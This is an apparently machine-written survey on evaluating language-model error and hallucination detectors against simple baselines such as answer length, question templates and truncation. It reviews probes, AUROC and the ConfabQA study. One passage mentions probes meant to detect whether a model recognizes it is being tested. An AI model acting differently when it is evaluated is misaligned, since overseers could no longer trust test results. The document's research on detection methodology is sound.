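# Simple baselines for language-model error detectors: length, template identity and shuffled labels

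## Error detectors and the visible cues they can exploit

An error detector is a program that scores how likely a language model's answer is to be wrong. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so people who use them on questions without an answer key want such a score. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute one, under names such as hallucination detection, uncertainty quantification and correctness probing. Many of these detectors do well in published tests. A good result can come from a real sign of error or from surface features, which are properties that anyone can read without access to the model's internals, such as the length of the answer or the dataset that supplied the question. To check, researchers can compare the detector with a baseline, a simple predictor built from surface features alone and scored on the same answers.

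### Four kinds of detector

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* sorts detectors into four groups by the source of their signal (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025).

Token-probability scores use numbers that the model already computes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest detector adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's tokens and treats a low total as a sign of a possible error. Each logarithm is zero or negative, so the total tends to fall as the answer grows, and the score partly measures length. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this arithmetic effect, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still describes length bias as a weakness of likelihood scores.

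Agreement scores compare a model's answers to the same question asked several times. Semantic entropy, a well-known version, uses a second model to group answers that entail each other and so mean the same thing. The detector then computes the entropy over the groups, which is zero if all the answers share one meaning and high if they are spread across many meanings.

Stated confidence is the simplest error detector to implement. The user asks the model to rate its own answer from 0 to 100, or asks whether the answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" as the score.

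A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's hidden states, the vectors of a few thousand numbers that the model computes at every layer and token as it processes text. Here the label is the correctness label, a grader's mark of correct or incorrect for the model's answer. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used the standard method in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They asked a model questions with known answers, let it respond freely, labeled each response by comparing it with the reference answer, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at one chosen layer and token.

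The most common use for all four is to set a threshold and flag the answers above it for a second look. Stated confidence suits closed models that return only text. Token probabilities and agreement need no labelled training data, so they are convenient for new question sets. Probes take little compute to run once trained, so developers also use them while the model is working. *HARISSA* (2026) describes a system that uses probes to decide which self-checks to run on a query. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used a probe to choose among several sampled continuations.

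### AUROC, with an example by hand

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this interpretation to radiologists and showed how to compute the area. Their method compares every abnormal case with every normal one, scores each comparison 1 if the abnormal case ranks higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise, and averages the scores. Their example used one reader's ratings of 51 abnormal and 58 normal brain scans, which gave 2,958 pairs and an AUROC of 0.893.

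Suppose a model gives five answers. The two wrong ones are 900 and 400 tokens long, the three correct ones are 300, 500 and 200 tokens long, and the "detector" is only the token count.

| | Correct, 300 | Correct, 500 | Correct, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong, 900** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wrong, 400** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Length ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the 500-token answer had been 400 tokens long, the misranked pair would have been a tie and the AUROC would have been 5.5/6, or 0.92. Lengthening the longest answer from 900 tokens to 9,000 would not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, but with only five answers, a random ordering does at least as well as length one time in five.

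Kang and colleagues used this measure to compare sixteen methods. The table below shows one method of each kind, applied to answers from LLaMA-3 8B, an open-weight model, on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and biographies (FactScore-Bio).

| Kind | Method | Needs | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | SAPLMA | hidden states, labelled data | 0.850 | 0.815 | 0.651 |
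| Token probability | MARS | token probabilities | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.660 |
| Agreement | Semantic entropy | several samples, token probabilities | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Stated confidence | Rating from 0 to 100 | text only | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.698 |

The probe leads clearly on the first two tasks and comes last on biographies. None of the sixteen methods is a surface-feature baseline, so the results don't show how close a detector using only token count or question wording would come to the 0.850 score.

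### How a cue gets into the score

A linear probe turns a hidden state h into an error probability p = σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of weights, b an offset, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for wrong answers and low for correct ones. Suppose training begins with all weights at zero and with b set so that p equals r, the share of wrong answers in the data. The first step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then moves w in the direction

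r(1 − r) × (mean h of wrong answers − mean h of correct answers).

That difference includes anything that differs on average between the two groups. If wrong answers are longer on average and the hidden state encodes length, the probe starts to pick up length along with any real sign of error, because the procedure doesn't distinguish the two. Later steps reweight the components by how well they jointly predict the label, so a cue that predicts well keeps its weight.

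Hidden states carry information about visible cues such as length and format. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a single linear layer on the hidden state predicts how many tokens the model has still to write, and *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) used hidden states to predict how many it had already written. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examined probes that seemed to tell deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning apart. One of the datasets offered two answer options and the others four, and input format alone was enough for a perfect separation. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same objection to probes that are supposed to show whether a model recognizes a test, because benchmark questions have a characteristic layout. According to *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions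 for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could also reach a high AUROC by inferring where in the reasoning a hidden state comes from and predicting the success rate typical of that position.

The question itself can also serve as a cue. Orgad and colleagues tested their probe at several tokens. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, it scored 0.76 at the last token of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the finished response. It did best, at 0.85, on the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. At the end of the question the model has not yet produced an answer, so the probe can only predict whether the answer will be correct, and Orgad and colleagues take the 0.76 to reflect the model's general ability to answer that question. Most wrong–correct pairs in an ordinary test set come from two different questions, so a score that tracks only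 question difficulty will rank many of them correctly.

Untrained detectors can also pick up cues, as the summed token probabilities above do. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length heuristics rival semantic entropy and other elaborate methods.

Researchers found the same problem in natural language inference, where a system decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, withheld the premise and trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypothesis alone. It got 67% right on the SNLI dataset, where guessing the most common class gets 34%, and about 53% on MultiNLI, against 35%. Crowd workers had written each hypothesis to fit an assigned class, and their wording was often predictable. Contradictions tended to contain negation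 words, and hypotheses that neither followed nor contradicted tended to be long. Three strong inference models that scored about 85% on the whole SNLI test set scored around 70% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested the same approach on ten datasets. It beat guessing the most common class on six of them and the best published system on one, and they asked that future dataset reports include the comparison. Predictors that see only part of the input became known as partial-input baselines. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) showed that data written by language models has the same problem.

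The nearest equivalent for error detectors is a question-only baseline, which uses only information available before the model starts to answer. How well it predicts errors depends heavily on the data. In *HARISSA*, a classifier fitted to the question text alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical questions. In tests of failure detection in AI agents, detectors can also exploit the position of the step that annotators mark as decisive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that where few failures have a real decisive step, a rule that always names the last step is almost always right.

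### Two claims that a high score is used to support

Researchers usually treat a high AUROC as evidence that the detector is useful, or that the model internally registers its error. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, drew both conclusions from one probe. They split traces (the reasoning text a model writes in one attempt at a problem) into chunks that each contain an intermediate answer, and trained the probe on the hidden state at the end of each chunk. As evidence that the probe is useful, they reported that stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high enough reduced token use by up to 24% without loss of accuracy. They also concluded that reasoning models "encode a notion of correctness".

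A detector's usefulness should be judged against a baseline such as token count, because detectors cost money and counting tokens is free. Agreement methods generate several answers to each question (*The Illusion of Progress* used ten), while a probe requires access to the model's weights and a set of graded answers. The improvement over token count can be tiny. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of errors in chest X-ray interpretation, a model with four features reached 0.858 and length alone reached 0.843.

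On this claim, the reason a detector works matters little until the data change, and a detector that uses only length is useful wherever length tracks error. For one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, a probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.82 on school mathematics but 0.56 on a set of logic problems, where a probe trained on the logic problems scored 0.67. A probe's score would drop like this if it relied on cues peculiar to mathematics problems, but also if it had found a genuine sign of correctness that is specific to the task. Orgad and colleagues interpret similar failures among their own probes in the second way.

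A baseline is needed to show that a detector's score reflects something the model represents about its own error. Length, format and difficulty are all potential confounds, variables linked to both the score and the label, and any of them could produce the association without such a representation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a good argument for requiring stronger evidence here than for some other probing targets. The model itself decides whether to refuse a question, so its hidden states must encode that decision somehow, but correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, which the model need not represent at all. A correctness probe therefore has to outperform the visible cues to support the claim. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicts the label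 better than chance, so the probe has to beat that score to show any signal beyond length. The margin over visible cues can be small. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) got 0.81 from a probe and 0.77 from text features on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Success at predicting a model's wrong answers can be poor evidence that a detector has found errors in the model's hidden states, and the reverse is also true. The question-text classifier in *HARISSA* has some practical value on BBH but never uses the model's hidden states. Goel and colleagues took multi-step arithmetic problems, replaced an early result in the model's context with a wrong value, and trained a probe to tell the corrupted contexts from clean ones. The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 in all five model variants. Among the corrupted problems alone,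 however, it was close to chance at predicting whether the model would end on a wrong answer or recover. The models' stated confidence did not help either, because it collapsed to two values with indistinguishable error rates. The planted values differ from the true ones in digits, units and size, so some surface cues line up with the label by construction. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and tested the probe on types of error left out of its training.

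*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists in the data, not that a given system uses it. So when a token count scores as well as a probe, the probe's score no longer supports the claim about the model, but the claim could still be true. A baseline that fails, in turn, does not rule out a cue. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset in which two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis, together determine the label. A system that sees both halves can score perfectly, but one that sees only one half cannot beat chance. Something similar could easily happen with error detectors. If long answers tend to be wrong in a mathematics set and short ones in a trivia set, length alone and dataset alone may each score near 0.5 on the combined data, while a baseline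 that uses both ranks the answers well.

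## Choosing and building the simple baselines

Cues can work in combination, so a single token count is rarely enough of a test. A more thorough procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the claim that the detector's score should support.
2. List everything that someone without the model's hidden states could know at the moment the detector gives its score.
3. Sort the list into groups of features, then train one baseline on each group and one on all of them together.
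4. Score every baseline on the same examples, labels and splits as the detector, and compare the detector with the strongest.

When the probe reads the hidden states needs the most care, because the text before that point often reveals more than the researcher intended. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on logic questions, using the hidden states just before the line on which the model gives its final answer. Earlier versions of the paper described this as "strictly pre-answer". In a later count, 871 of 1,557 readable answers (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion in the reasoning, so the probe could do well by checking a conclusion that was already there. Kirin then ran a new test on the first 48 generated tokens, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

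### A catalogue of surface features

| Feature | Known | How to record it | Why it can track error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | before | one column per template | some question patterns are harder than others |
| Dataset | before | one column per dataset | error rates and formats differ |
| Topic | before | one column per topic | the model knows some subjects better |
| Option count | before | number of choices | guesses succeed less often with more options |
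| Question length | before | tokens or characters | long questions can impose more conditions |
| Rated difficulty | before | level set by annotators or the benchmark | hard questions produce more errors |
| Trace length | after | tokens generated | hard problems tend to take longer |
| Step count | after | numbered steps or paragraphs | as for length, but less affected by wordiness |
| Answer form | after | number, phrase, letter, refusal or unreadable | graders may count refusals and unreadable answers as wrong |
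| Hedging words | after | "might", "I think" and similar, per 100 words | models hedge somewhat more when wrong |
| Truncation | after | yes if the trace hit the token limit | a cut-off trace may contain no answer |

Option count can predict errors even when a model guesses at random. Suppose half the questions on a test have two options and half have four. The model gets 50% of the two-option questions wrong and 75% of the four-option ones, so four-option questions make up 60% of its wrong answers but only 33% of its correct ones. The AUROC of a yes-or-no feature is (1 + its share among wrong answers − its share among correct answers) / 2, which is 0.63 here.

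*What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 13 question sets and found that the share of answers labeled risky rose with question length for open-ended questions, but stayed low regardless of length when the answer could be copied from a supplied passage. A baseline should therefore let the weight on length differ between question formats.

Human difficulty ratings only roughly match how hard a question is for a particular model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes predicted human-rated difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the models' own success rates with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. A baseline built on human ratings can therefore miss much of what makes a question hard for the model.

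Hedging is a weak cue for errors. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found "might", "could", "think" and "believe" more often in incorrect mathematical explanations than in correct ones. But in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gave an AUROC of just 0.56. Prewritten answers can be easier to tell apart. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Namjoo and colleagues, who used six features based on negation, hedging and length to separate correct from incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They reached an AUROC of 0.715 without using the questions.

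Truncation is easy to overlook and can account for most of the error labels. When Kirin let a model write at most 224 tokens per school mathematics problem, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers counted as correct. Many of the errors at the lower limit were solutions cut off by the token limit, so a detector trained on them learns partly to predict which solutions will be long.

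The same features can work very well on one task and fail on another. *Code Correctness Is Not in the Text* (Chi, 2026) took traces from one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and fitted easy-to-compute features separately for mathematics, science and programming. The features included summaries of token probabilities and measures of how far each passage reused the words of earlier passages. On complete traces, the AUROC was 0.982 in mathematics, 0.841 in science and 0.407 in programming. Chi then designed 83 features for code, and the best combination of four reached only 0.556. In mathematics the most important feature was how often a trace returned to earlier vocabulary, while in science token probabilities alone did nearly as well as the full set. A large margin over the mathematics features on code would therefore mean little, because that baseline is no better than chance. Token probabilities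 also belong in a separate group, because they take little compute but aren't always available to someone who has only the text.

### Matching baselines to claims

If a detector will filter finished answers, the baseline can use every feature in the table, including the final length and whether the trace was complete. Kirin's probe did better than random at choosing among finished candidate answers, but surface features did about as well as the probe.

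An early warning has to arrive while the model is still writing, so its baselines can use features of the question and the text written so far, but not final length, later hedging or truncation. On the first 48 tokens, Kirin's probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. But on a second set of questions, a baseline that added simple facts about the question matched the probe.

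Beating a baseline built on word counts does not show that a model has internal knowledge of its own errors, because the probe may simply be better at recognizing hard questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, therefore used a second model as the baseline, either another language model or an embedding model (one that turns text into vectors for search and comparison). They gave it the same questions and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and five datasets, these probes did about as well in most cases as probes trained on the first model's own hidden states. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned two models of around 70 billion parameters to predict their own and each other's correctness, and similarly found that neither was better at predicting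 its own.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding a real difference, since two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They scored the probes, without retraining them, only on questions where the two models disagreed. A model's own probe led by about 5% on factual questions but had no lead on mathematical ones. This is decent evidence that the factual probes pick up something specific to the model. The size of the lead is harder to interpret, because this subset puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. One model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any signal of the second model's own success misleads the outside probe, though it would usually help on ordinary questions.

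When a probe is claimed to transfer to new datasets, the baseline should be tested on those datasets too. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions, before the model had produced any answer, and found that they also predicted success on other knowledge datasets. They took this as a sign of something deeper than dataset-specific cues. However, some simple cues also carry over between datasets. If questions about obscure people are hard in one trivia set, they are probably hard in the next. The right comparison is a question-only baseline trained on the same trivia questions and tested on the new datasets without refitting.

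### The ConfabQA study

Vladimir Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* is unusually thorough about baselines. It tests whether the hidden state before the first generated token shows that a small model is about to confabulate, meaning give a confident wrong answer instead of refusing. Many question sets mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training data ends. In such a set, "wrong" is nearly the same label as "after the cutoff", so a probe can score well by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

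Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, breaks this link by adding a third category, obscure facts from before the cutoff. Of its 784 questions, 143 concern well-known facts from before the cutoff, 488 concern facts from after it, and 153 concern the obscure facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, probably saw the obscure answers in training but answered only 33% of those questions correctly, compared with 62% of the well-known ones and 19% of those about facts from after the cutoff.

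The probe competed with four baselines, all of which saw only the prompt or labels attached to it:

- a word baseline, which weights the words and word pairs in the question;
- a count baseline, with features such as length, number of capitalized words, and any year mentioned;
- the count baseline plus the subject area (science, history, culture or cinema);
- the same again plus the category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff).

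All used the same five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is used once as the test set. The results below are for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent of questions classified correctly. The margin is the probe's accuracy minus that of the strongest of the four baselines.

| Target | Most common label | Words | Counts | + subject | + category | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
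| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 66.7 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Refusal or confabulation | 73.2 | 82.0 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |

The correctness probe scores 12.4 points higher than a rule that always predicts the most common label, but 2.4 points higher than the strongest baseline, a gap smaller than the variation between folds. Baselines with more features were not always stronger. The count baseline did best on the obscure questions and the word baseline did best on refusals, so it was useful to run all four.

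Refusal gave a clearer result. On Gemma 2 2B, the probe's margin for telling refusals from confabulations was 16.3 points. On Llama 3.2 3B it was only 2.2 points, but there was little room for more because Llama refused so often that always predicting a refusal was right 91.9% of the time. On Qwen3-1.7B, the contrast between refusal and correctness depended on the grader. When a stricter grader with web search relabeled the answers, the margin over the word baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points for refusal and rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points for correctness.

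Kazei's largest correctness margins came from other question sets. On samples with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Llama's probe beat the strongest baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B's margins on the same sets were 4.4 and 9.6. A larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached only 5.8 on PopQA, so size alone does not explain the gap. Part of Llama's lead came from detecting refusals, which counted as incorrect, but its margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 with refusals removed. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage in Llama's training that teaches it to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure. A study of either model alone would have led to a misleading general conclusion.

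Kazei also transferred each correctness probe between the three question sets without refitting it. The Llama probe kept 81% of its margin over the most-common-label rule, while the Gemma and Qwen probes fell below that rule on average. Because this margin is not measured over the prompt baselines, the 81% alone does not rule out a text cue that all three sets share.

A remaining weakness of the ConfabQA splits is that near-copies of a question can fall on both sides, because the questions come from 21 files of templates such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in {year}?" Kazei argues that this helps the baselines at least as much as the probe. That is plausible for the word baseline, but Kazei did not test the claim by keeping all questions from each file on the same side of the split.

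### Baselines that are too weak

A linear model with one feature can only give scores that always rise or always fall as the feature increases. Suppose the wrong answers are 50 and 950 tokens long, and the correct ones are 400, 500 and 600. Length ranks three of the six wrong-correct pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, while distance from 500 tokens ranks all six correctly. A pattern like this could easily arise if short answers include failed attempts and long ones come from hard problems. Adding a model that can fit curves, such as a random forest, or dividing length into bands lets the baseline capture it.

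Carlo Di Cicco made this check in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. A linear model using prompt length had an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the probe. A random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network did no better with length, so the linear model was not missing a nonlinear effect. The baseline may have been missing a task's difficulty tier, though. The 444 programming tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not include the tier as a feature. Some of the gap between 0.657 and 0.881 is probably due to difficulty that prompt length doesn't capture.

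A baseline can also be at a disadvantage if it is scored on different folds from the probe. In ConfabQA, the probe's accuracy at predicting correctness had a standard deviation of three to six points across folds, so a margin of a few points could come from an easier test set. Scoring both methods on the same folds removes much of this noise. The folds also need to be free of leakage. Kirin found that an earlier paper had built several rows from each source item and split the rows at random, which put rows from the same item in both the training and test data and inflated the results.

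A baseline can also be useless simply because its feature never changes. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) examines how early a probe can predict success. David gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with rated difficulty, and trained a separate probe after 4, 8, 16 and more tokens of reasoning, up to 512. After four tokens the probe's AUROC was already 0.84. The baselines were the model's uncertainty about the next token and the length of the prefix, and the best combination of the two reached 0.59. Prefix length couldn't help because each probe was trained on prefixes of the same length.

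Prefix length could not have contributed to that 0.59, because the combination scored best at the eight-token mark, where every prefix is eight tokens long. Prefix length is also constant at every other mark, since traces that end earlier drop out, shrinking the sample from 1,500 at four tokens to 566 at 512. Every pair is therefore tied on this feature, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The combined baseline thus tests against next-token uncertainty alone. The full length of the trace does vary, but it is not yet known after four tokens.

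Rated difficulty was available and would have been a much stronger baseline. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Hard problems therefore account for about 82% of the wrong answers and 27% of the correct ones, and the formula for a yes-or-no feature gives a score of (1 + 0.82 − 0.27) / 2, or about 0.77. A baseline using only the easy or hard label would have cut the probe's lead from about 0.25 to 0.07. The four-token probe still scored 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones, so it detects more than the easy or hard label, though differences in difficulty within each group could explain part of that.

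The token limit raises another doubt about the labels. David capped generation at 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached the cap. The two success rates imply about 620 wrong answers. If most of the capped traces counted as wrong, the probe was largely predicting which problems would need more than 512 tokens, which may well be predictable from the question.

### Baselines that are too strong

A baseline can also be too strong for any legitimate detector to beat, most plainly when one of its features is the label under another name. Kazei also trained a probe to tell whether a question was about something after the cutoff. The category column records exactly this, so a baseline that used it scored 100%. Kazei reported the figure but left it out of the comparison.

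The label can also leak in a way that is harder to see, through where the text is cut. In its mathematics test, Kirin cut each solution at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first, to hide the answer from the probe. A solution that never reaches the correct number can only be cut at the final-answer line, so the length of the text depended on the label. Length features scored 0.687, and nobody can tell how much of that came from the cut. The same is true of the probe's score of 0.745, because the probe read the same texts.

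Other baselines use information that the detector never had. The category label in ConfabQA is a mild example, since a person assigned it and no user would supply it with a question. If the claim is that the probe gives a useful early warning, it should be compared with the best baseline that doesn't use the category, which widens its margin on all questions from 2.4 to 4.5 points. The baseline should include the category if the claim is that the model represents which particular facts it lacks, because merely recognizing obscure questions doesn't support that claim.

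Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, built a stronger baseline that compares the wording of a hallucinated answer with that of the reference answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used test set. Detectors in ordinary use have no reference answer, but the comparison is still reasonable on HaluEval, because in this setup the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, and a probe can exploit the same difference in wording. When the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval's questions, the score of one of their probes fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The baseline is therefore good at exposing a flawed test set but unsuitable for judging a detector that works on live answers. Its score on HaluBench, a set they treat as live, is also uncertain, since they report 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another.

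### The advantage of choosing the best layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer of a model and report the best one. The highest of many noisy scores tends to lie above chance even if no layer contains any signal. With 29 independent layers and a standard error of 2 points each, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average. Neighboring layers carry similar information, so the real effect is smaller. Kazei estimated it by scrambling the labels and repeating the search over all 29 layers. In these scrambled runs, the best probe's margin averaged 0.6 points and exceeded 1.3 points 5% of the time. Llama's margin of 0.9 points for correctness on balanced ConfabQA samples is therefore not evidence of a signal, but its margins above 20 points on the other sets are far too large for this bias to explain.

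Di Cicco avoided the problem by choosing the layer using only the training data in each of 50 splits, then scoring the chosen probe once on the test data. The most frequently chosen layer was selected in only 16 splits, a sign of how arbitrary a single "best layer" can be.

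## Reasoning length as a predictor of error

Trace length is the easiest surface feature to test on a reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, recommend it as a standard baseline for other error detectors. The rule is that a longer trace means a higher risk of error. Published AUROCs for this rule range from chance level to 0.965, so one study's result is a poor guide to how well the rule will work on another dataset.

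### Why wrong traces tend to be longer

In 2025 Alexandros Dimakis pointed out that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, wrote longer traces for its wrong answers than for its correct ones. Devic and colleagues cite four later studies that found the same pattern. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for correct ones, depending on the benchmark.

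Longer reasoning is associated with more errors partly because hard problems need more steps and also produce more errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on. The model wrote about 5,300 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and got 96% right. On problems from AIME, a harder contest, it wrote about 16,100 tokens per problem and got 72% right.

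Other causes have to do with the attempt rather than the problem. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) found that in long traces, models dropped promising approaches early, repeated themselves without new insight, and lost coherence when outputs grew very long. Models also explored alternatives after they had reached the right answer, which lengthens correct traces and so weakens length as a predictor of error. At the extreme, a model gets stuck in a loop, as OpenThinker3-7B did when Devic and colleagues made it always choose the most likely next token. They let it sample more freely to avoid this.

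Token limits explain part of the length gap between wrong and correct traces, since a trace that reaches the limit has the maximum length and often contains no answer. When Braun and colleagues excluded truncated outputs, wrong traces were still longer on all four benchmarks.

### Building the baseline

The simplest choice is to count every token the model generates, including both reasoning and final answer, as Braun and colleagues did. If the detector reads only the reasoning, the count should cover only the reasoning. Devic and colleagues found little sign that the count could be distorted by a prompt asking the model to discuss its confidence. When they asked three of their larger models for an answer alone, the average AUROC of length changed by 0.005 or less. Counts from different models should be ranked separately, because each model has its own tokenizer and typical length. When Braun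 and colleagues pooled three models on TriviaQA, the length distribution had a second peak that came from the models rather than the questions.

The baseline should treat longer reasoning as more likely to be wrong, and the researcher should fix that direction before looking at the test data. Althoubi notes that the wrong sign turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28. The usual direction doesn't always hold, though. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without reasoning training, length had an AUROC of 0.44 on the factual questions of NonambigQA when the prompt asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and 0.65 when it asked for five guesses. Yi and colleagues cite work in which accuracy first rises with trace length and then falls, so a baseline that can fit a curve is worth running alongside the plain length count.

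Truncated traces need an explicit rule. Suppose a share s of the wrong answers were cut off at the limit, and no correct ones were. Each truncated trace then ranks above every correct trace, and the AUROC of length is

s + (1 − s) × A,

where A is its AUROC on the traces that finished. If s is 0.3 and A is 0.6, length scores 0.72, and much of that comes from a limit the researcher picked. The share can be this high in practice. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens, a generous limit, but 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's AIME traces still ended without a readable answer, and these made up 28% of its errors. On MATH-500 the figure was about a tenth.

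Dropping truncated traces tends to remove hard problems. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, Braun and colleagues could score only about 926 of every 1,000 responses from Qwen3.5. The best practice is to report the AUROC with and without truncated traces, along with the number of truncated traces and the token limit. Limits vary widely between studies, and length baselines measured under very different limits are hardly comparable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers used to test open-weight reasoning models on AIME, with limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

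### Length compared with stated confidence

Devic and colleagues tested four reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, all derived from Qwen2.5, on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Eight datasets are multiple choice and cover medicine, science, general academic knowledge and predicting a person's income from census data. The other two, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for short free-text answers. The researchers compared length with stated confidence under three prompts. The table gives the average AUROCs for the prompt that asks for a rating from 0 to 100. "Both" is the sum of the two scores after rescaling each to the same mean and spread, which can be done without correctness labels.

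| Model | Size | Reasoning training | Stated confidence | Length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 32B | no | 0.684 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 32B | yes | 0.745 | 0.738 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 32B | yes | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 32B | yes | 0.760 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 32B | yes | 0.724 | 0.685 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 7B | no | 0.605 | 0.570 | 0.612 |
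| Nemotron | 7B | yes | 0.664 | 0.695 | 0.712 |
| OpenThinker3 | 7B | yes | 0.620 | 0.625 | 0.660 |

For the reasoning models, token count predicts errors about as well as the model's stated confidence. The two signals also differ enough that, among the larger reasoning models, their sum beat either one alone in about nine out of ten combinations of model, prompt and dataset. A new detector that beats stated confidence by two or three points may therefore be no better than stated confidence plus a token count.

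Scores for length varied widely around these averages. For OpenThinker2, length scored 0.841 on TriviaQA but 0.584 on SuperGPQA, where the model answered only 46% of the graduate-level questions correctly. Length generally predicted errors better on datasets where the model was more accurate, and for three of the models the correlation between accuracy and length score was between 0.63 and 0.74. But low accuracy alone can't explain the weak scores. With reasoning switched off, Althoubi's Qwen3-8B solved only 19% of AIME problems, yet length scored at least 0.757 on all of his open-ended mathematics sets.

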